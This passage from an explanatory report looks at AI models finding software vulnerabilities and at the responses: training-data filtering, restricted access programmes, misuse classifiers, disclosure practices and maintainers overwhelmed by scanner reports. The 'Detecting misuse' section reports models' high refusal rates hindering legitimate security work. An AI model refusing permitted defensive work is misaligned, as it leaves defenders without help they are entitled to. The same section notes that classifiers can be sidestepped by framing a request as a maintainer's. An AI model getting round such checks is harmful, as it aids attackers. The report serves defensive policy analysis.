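Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models kept trailing by four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against this extrapolation because its results do not show whether open models can repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The restriction matters less for attacks that don't require the strongest model, such as the PaperCut attack, in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model.

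### How much comes from public bug discussions?

None of these tests measures how much public bug discussions helped. RAND compared people with and without AI, and AISI compared one model with another. Researchers could isolate the effect of bug threads only by comparing beginners whose models differed solely in whether they had learned from such threads or could read them. The models in these studies had also learned to program, run security tools and recognise famous flaws, and any of these skills could explain their success.

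The curl findings suggest that reading code matters more than remembering complaints. Stenberg observes that people report bugs they run into, while AI tends to find problems that no user ever ran into. The scanner can't have learned of those problems from users' reports, though a developer might have mentioned some of them in a code review. And curl's users have been reporting faults for almost thirty years, so a less polished program might have more old complaints left to exploit.

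There is clearer evidence that models benefit from text about recognised vulnerabilities. The May scan of curl used the project's published list of past flaws to look for similar ones. Stenberg also describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who check each new set of fixes for omissions and related mistakes. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public tracker, where attackers can read about them before a corrected release is available. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time. But somebody has already identified these flaws as security problems, unlike the bug in Fernleaf's thread.

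How much an unrecognised bug thread helps a beginner also depends on how well the model handles the other stages of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance of confirming it, a 1% chance of building an exploit and a 50% chance of reaching a target. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 4,000 chance of success. The table shows what happens if bug threads double the chance of finding a flaw and a better model raises the chance of building an exploit to 40%.

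| Chance of finding a flaw | 1% chance of building an exploit | 40% chance of building an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, without bug threads | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20%, with bug threads | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |

Bug threads add one success per 4,000 attempts with the weaker model, which hardly matters, but one per 100 with the stronger model. The same threads could therefore become valuable to beginners once a model can build exploits for them. This assumes the threads still double the chance of finding a flaw. A model that can write the exploit may also be good enough to find the flaw from the code alone, in which case the threads would add less.

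## What can model developers and software projects do?

The most direct step for model developers would be to leave bug discussions out of the training data, so that a model can't memorise old threads. Researchers have tested such filtering on other dangerous subjects, mainly biology, with good results. Filtering is harder to apply to flaws that nobody has recognised, and it can't stop a model from looking up a thread while it works.

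### Filtering the training data

In the most thorough public test of filtering training data, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it judged harmless.

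The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of question about dangerous biology, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on chosen text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

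Those earlier safeguards include *unlearning*, which is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. It is much cheaper than training a new model, but less durable. One unlearning method worked about as well as filtering at first, but quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

A biology filter can rely on vocabulary, but vocabulary wouldn't identify Fernleaf's thread as a security risk, because the thread is about captions. To filter it out for that reason, a developer would first have to recognise the vulnerability, which everybody in the thread missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels for so much text as a critical challenge for any filter, and unrecognised vulnerabilities must be among the hardest things to label.

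False alarms matter much less to a developer filtering training data than to someone hunting for flaws, because deleting a harmless thread only loses a little training text. Deleting the 232 gRPC issues that Simion and colleagues' classifier flagged would have removed only 2.3% of the tracker, including all 52 issues that the expert confirmed. But nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the classifier missed. The corpus would also still contain the fixes and their commit messages unless the developer removed them.

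Deleting every bug discussion would avoid the labelling problem. Issues and pull requests made up only 3.4% of the text that BigCode assembled for its largest model, but they include many of the examples that show faulty code beside its repair. A model trained without them would probably be worse at fixing bugs, including vulnerabilities. No published experiment appears to have measured how much worse, or whether such a model would be less able to find flaws by reading code. The second question matters because the best evidence so far suggests that strong models find many flaws this way.

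A finer filter could delete only part of a thread, such as the developer's remark about memory. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents can remove too much good material. *DETER* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering individual tokens gives a better balance between what a model loses and what it keeps, and becomes more effective in larger models. They also found that it works less well if it starts late in training, so it would do little for models that have already learned from the threads.

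### Storing security knowledge in a removable part

Defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, so some researchers have tried to make it removable from a model instead of leaving it out of the training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. On cybersecurity text, training always updated the cybersecurity module but updated the rest of the model only half the time, so much of the new knowledge ended up in the module. A company could switch the module on for verified defenders and off for everyone else without training two models.

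In a test on a model with 800 million weights, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering out its subject, and the model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on general text. The method also worked better than filtering when only part of the sensitive text was labeled. That would help with bug discussions, many of which would be unlabeled. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a related method that still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

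However, the cybersecurity text in this experiment consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted such text, not whether they could find vulnerabilities. The general training text included ordinary source code, which may teach a model a lot about flaws. The attempt to restore the missing knowledge used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in the biology experiment. The largest models had 5 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading models have.

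*Beyond Data Filtering* says that the leading laboratories already filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. No leading developer appears to have announced that it filters out bug discussions. Removable modules are still a research idea.

### What filtering cannot prevent

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test of 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still understand and use the passages. The unlearning method prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the passages together.

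A coding agent is in an open-book situation whenever it can search the web or a project's history, as Claude did with Ghostscript. A model that had never trained on Fernleaf's thread could open it in July, read that long captions don't fit in memory, and infer the vulnerability. Filtering the training data would prevent this only if the developer removed so much knowledge about memory errors that the model would be of little use to programmers.

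O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find dangerous text, a model adds little, since a person could use the same tool. This argument is less reassuring when nobody has recognised that a bug is a vulnerability. A beginner who found the bug thread would learn that a photo program crashes, but would need the model to explain why that was valuable.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

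Companies can also limit who uses a model, regardless of what it has learned. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

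OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier. Both companies have since let in many more people.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Individuals can verify their identity automatically to get access for security work |
| April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| April | OpenAI | Vetted defenders get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, as the programme expands to thousands of people |
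| June | Anthropic | Access grows to more than 200 companies and governments |
| August | OpenAI | Vetted defenders get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | Anthropic | A verification programme with three levels of access replaces Glasswing's single list |

The OpenAI entries draw on Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The June figure is from Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which also describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

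In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie accepted that letting the largest vendors repair their software first was sensible. But they objected to a private company deciding which critical systems to defend first, and argued that fifty organisations could not replace the wider research community's expertise. People who understand medical devices or industrial controls were mostly left out, although models may need their help most. Schneier and Lie called for funded access for academics, independent audits and published performance figures.

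By October, Anthropic had answered part of this objection. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lets independent researchers, maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards apply as individuals, but only for the lowest level, Defense Access. The two higher levels, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the highest level in depth, while former Glasswing members move to it without a new review for current models. The organisations Anthropic chose first therefore still have an advantage over newcomers.

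OpenAI has concentrated on making its security models cheaper and easier to access. It opened them to more companies that protect other organisations (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026), which could reach some of the organisations that Schneier and Lie worried about.

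Restricting access to the best models delays attackers, but perhaps not for long. The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only months.

### Detecting misuse

Public models come with classifiers that block some security requests. Anthropic says anyone can still use its generally available models to review code, repair known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The classifiers may interrupt other work, such as analysing malicious programs or checking whether an exploit works. Verified users face fewer blocks, but Anthropic normally has to keep records of what they do to check for misuse.

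This approach is hard to apply to bug discussions because an attacker who asks a model to read Fernleaf's thread and explain the crash is making the same request a maintainer would. The rule about one's own source code is also hard to enforce for open-source software, since anyone can download Fernleaf and present it as their own project. A classifier is more likely to detect misuse once someone asks for a working exploit, which ordinary debugging does not require. Anthropic's description of the programme gives no figures for how much misuse the classifiers catch.

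Stricter blocking also hinders defenders. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be affected. Attackers and defenders who meet too many refusals can both switch to an open-weight model, but defenders may then have to settle for a weaker model than the verified programmes offer.

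### Keeping a flaw quiet

Software projects have their own ways of keeping information from attackers. Each of them hides something different.

| Practice | What it hides | What attackers can still see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder's explanation and example | The faulty code | Fewer people can help with the repair |
| Embargo, an agreement among several parties to say nothing until a set date | The flaw's existence | The faulty code, and the fix if developers publish it early | Users outside the agreement cannot protect themselves |
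| Neutral commit message | The statement that a change concerns security | The change itself | Users cannot tell that an update is urgent |
| Delayed publication of the test | An input that may trigger the flaw | The change itself | Outsiders find it harder to check the repair |

These practices work best before a fix exists. Afterwards, an open-source project often has a private bug report and a public fix for the same flaw. For example, Malcolm noted that the public commit fixing the flaw Claude found in Ghostscript refers to a bug report that the public cannot open. The private report hid the explanation, but the reference to it gave readers a reason to suspect that the change mattered for security.

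In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview triggered most of the Firefox flaws without the ticket or the test, so keeping them secret may achieve little once the fix is public. The researchers didn't run a comparison in which the model had all the material, so withholding it may still have slowed the model down. The missing material probably mattered more for the weaker models, which triggered fewer flaws.

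A project could avoid the problem by preparing fixes in private and publishing them only with the release. Microsoft does roughly this with Windows, releasing most fixes in updates on the second Tuesday of each month. But open-source projects depend on volunteers who review changes in public. If only a few trusted people can see a fix, they have to do all the work on it.

Neutral commit messages can also harm users. Before the Debian break-in of 2003, few people had installed the fix because nobody had said that it concerned security. The maintainers in that case didn't know that it did, but users are just as uninformed when maintainers know and don't tell them. As models get better at reading code changes, attackers will more easily recognize security fixes that maintainers don't announce, while users still won't know that they need to install them.

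None of the four practices would have protected Fernleaf from March to October, because projects can keep a flaw secret only after they recognise it. Curl's developers instead take reports of lesser flaws in public, so that more people can help with the repair. This also gives attackers more time, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile when a flaw is hard to exploit.

### Closing the source code

Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its main program's source code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source project. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives AI as the reason. Pumfleet argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have a model search public code systematically. Pumfleet compares open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes a separate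 version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

FOSS Force (2026) criticised Cal.com's decision to go closed source. A reader there pointed out that models are becoming good at reconstructing source code from finished programs, so all software may soon be open in practice. A commenter on Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) argued that the company should use AI to find and fix its flaws instead.

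The Windows experiment supports the reader's point, since Mythos Preview triggered most of the flaws without Microsoft's source code. But the point applies less to Cal.com than to Windows. People install Windows on their own computers, so an attacker can take the finished program apart. A company that runs its software on its own servers can keep even the finished program private, so outsiders can only test it remotely.

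After a company closes its code, people still have their old copies. Any old flaw that survives in the private version is visible in those copies, and the public discussions about it remain available. Pumfleet says the company has rewritten important parts of its private code, including the handling of logins and data, which would make the old copies less useful to an attacker. But the company also loses outsiders who might have reported flaws. Closing the source code is therefore a plausible defence for some online services, but it would do little for a program like Fernleaf that people install themselves.

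### Repairing faster

The more reliable response to quick exploits is to shorten the time users go without a fix. Mozilla did this by moving Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day and goes into the next update, users wait about 15 days on average with monthly updates and between 3 and 4 days with weekly ones.

Mozilla can also publish an urgent fix separately. But Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour, so even a weekly schedule leaves a dangerous period, though a much shorter one.

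An update protects people only after they install it. Firefox makes this easy, and for some urgent Windows flaws Microsoft releases fixes that take effect without a restart. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial controls are much harder to update, because they often have fixed maintenance periods, cannot stop working, or depend on a manufacturer for every update. They suggest reducing the number of flaws in the first place, for example by rewriting critical parts in memory-safe languages or adding protections that block whole classes of exploit.

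Projects could also reread their old public issues for security problems before someone else does. If the expert in the gRPC review had spent 15 minutes on each of the 232 flagged threads, the review would have taken 58 hours, or a little over an hour for each vulnerability found. A current model could do much of the reading, though someone would still have to check its conclusions.

This does more good than filtering because it protects users from every attacker and every model, including models that have already trained on the threads. It has a drawback when a fix is already out, as with Fernleaf's caption flaw. When a CVE is published, users learn that they should install the April release, but attackers also learn what is wrong with the February one. The alternative is to hope that no attacker reads the thread, which becomes riskier as models improve.

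No project seems to have published the results of such a review. Most maintainers are probably too busy with new reports.

### One maintainer and 372 reports

Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026 to get reports to open-source projects faster. Until then, specialists had checked most of its models' findings before projects received them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join the scanner receive the findings without human review.

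The findings appear to be good. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standards for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but those from Anthropic were as good as people's reports, and sometimes better.

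One of the first projects to join was radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, and its main developer, who writes as pancake, maintains it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports by email two weeks after applying, each explaining a flaw and how to reproduce it. pancake tested them all and found no false positives. The project had already used automated testing tools for years, and pancake had fixed the bugs found with OpenAI's security tools earlier in the year.

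radare2's policy is to disclose and fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours. This is reasonable when one report arrives at a time, but impossible for one person with 372. pancake's employer, the security company NowSecure, allowed a couple of weeks for the work, and with the help of AI models pancake fixed about 200 flaws in four days. At 50 a day, the whole batch would take more than a week. Most hobby projects don't have an employer willing to pay for that.

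Pancake also could not simply accept the fixes that came with the reports, because many treated the symptom and not the cause, overlooked how the program was meant to work, or left similar bugs nearby. Following up one report could reveal four more, and the original 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require larger changes. Part of this growth came from pancake's thoroughness, but a careful attacker could have followed the same leads.

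Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. This protects overworked maintainers from too much email, but the flaws remain in their code, and an attacker with a good model can look for them whether or not the project enrols.

Anthropic's overall figures show the same shortage of time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's totals for May, but Anthropic has published newer ones.

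| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers are fixing a larger share of reported flaws than in May, but the number without a known fix has tripled. The true backlog is probably smaller than that number suggests, because about 63% of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check, and some may be wrong. Anthropic said in a statement in SecurityWeek that it also misses some fixes that projects don't announce, but it acknowledged that Mythos Preview is adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Anthropic lowered some totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard*.

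These figures also provide some of the openness that Schneier and Lie wanted. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. That rate includes real bugs that maintainers may never fix, and it may not hold for the more than 30,000 findings the firms have not examined. Other outsiders can judge few of the findings for themselves, because Anthropic withholds the details until the disclosure period ends. In an early assessment, the Atlantic Council found published details for only 27 of 1,611 entries.

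Anthropic has also created a $35 million fund for open-source security, made up of credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Grants for fixing flaws and automating repairs should help, but pancake's account suggests that maintainers also need paid time to decide which repairs are right.

### Disclosure deadlines and legal duties

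People who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until a fix is available, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* explains. The deadline puts pressure on companies that might otherwise ignore a report. With strong models, there are reasons to lengthen the deadline and reasons to shorten it. Maintainers with hundreds of reports need more time, but waiting 90 days is riskier than it used to be, because someone else with a similar model may find the same flaw in the meantime.

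Anthropic gives maintainers more time to deal with its scanner's findings. Pogorelec reports that findings without human review have no compulsory 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms one through its usual process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. A project like radare2 therefore avoids having 372 deadlines on the same day, but a serious flaw could stay unfixed, and unknown to users, for much longer than three months. radare2 itself, by contrast, has a 24-hour rule.

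The law is moving towards faster reporting, at least for companies. The vulnerability reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, began on 11 September 2026, according to TNW (2026). Manufacturers must now notify the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A manufacturer that included Fernleaf's code in a product would therefore not have to report the caption flaw until it learned of such an attack.
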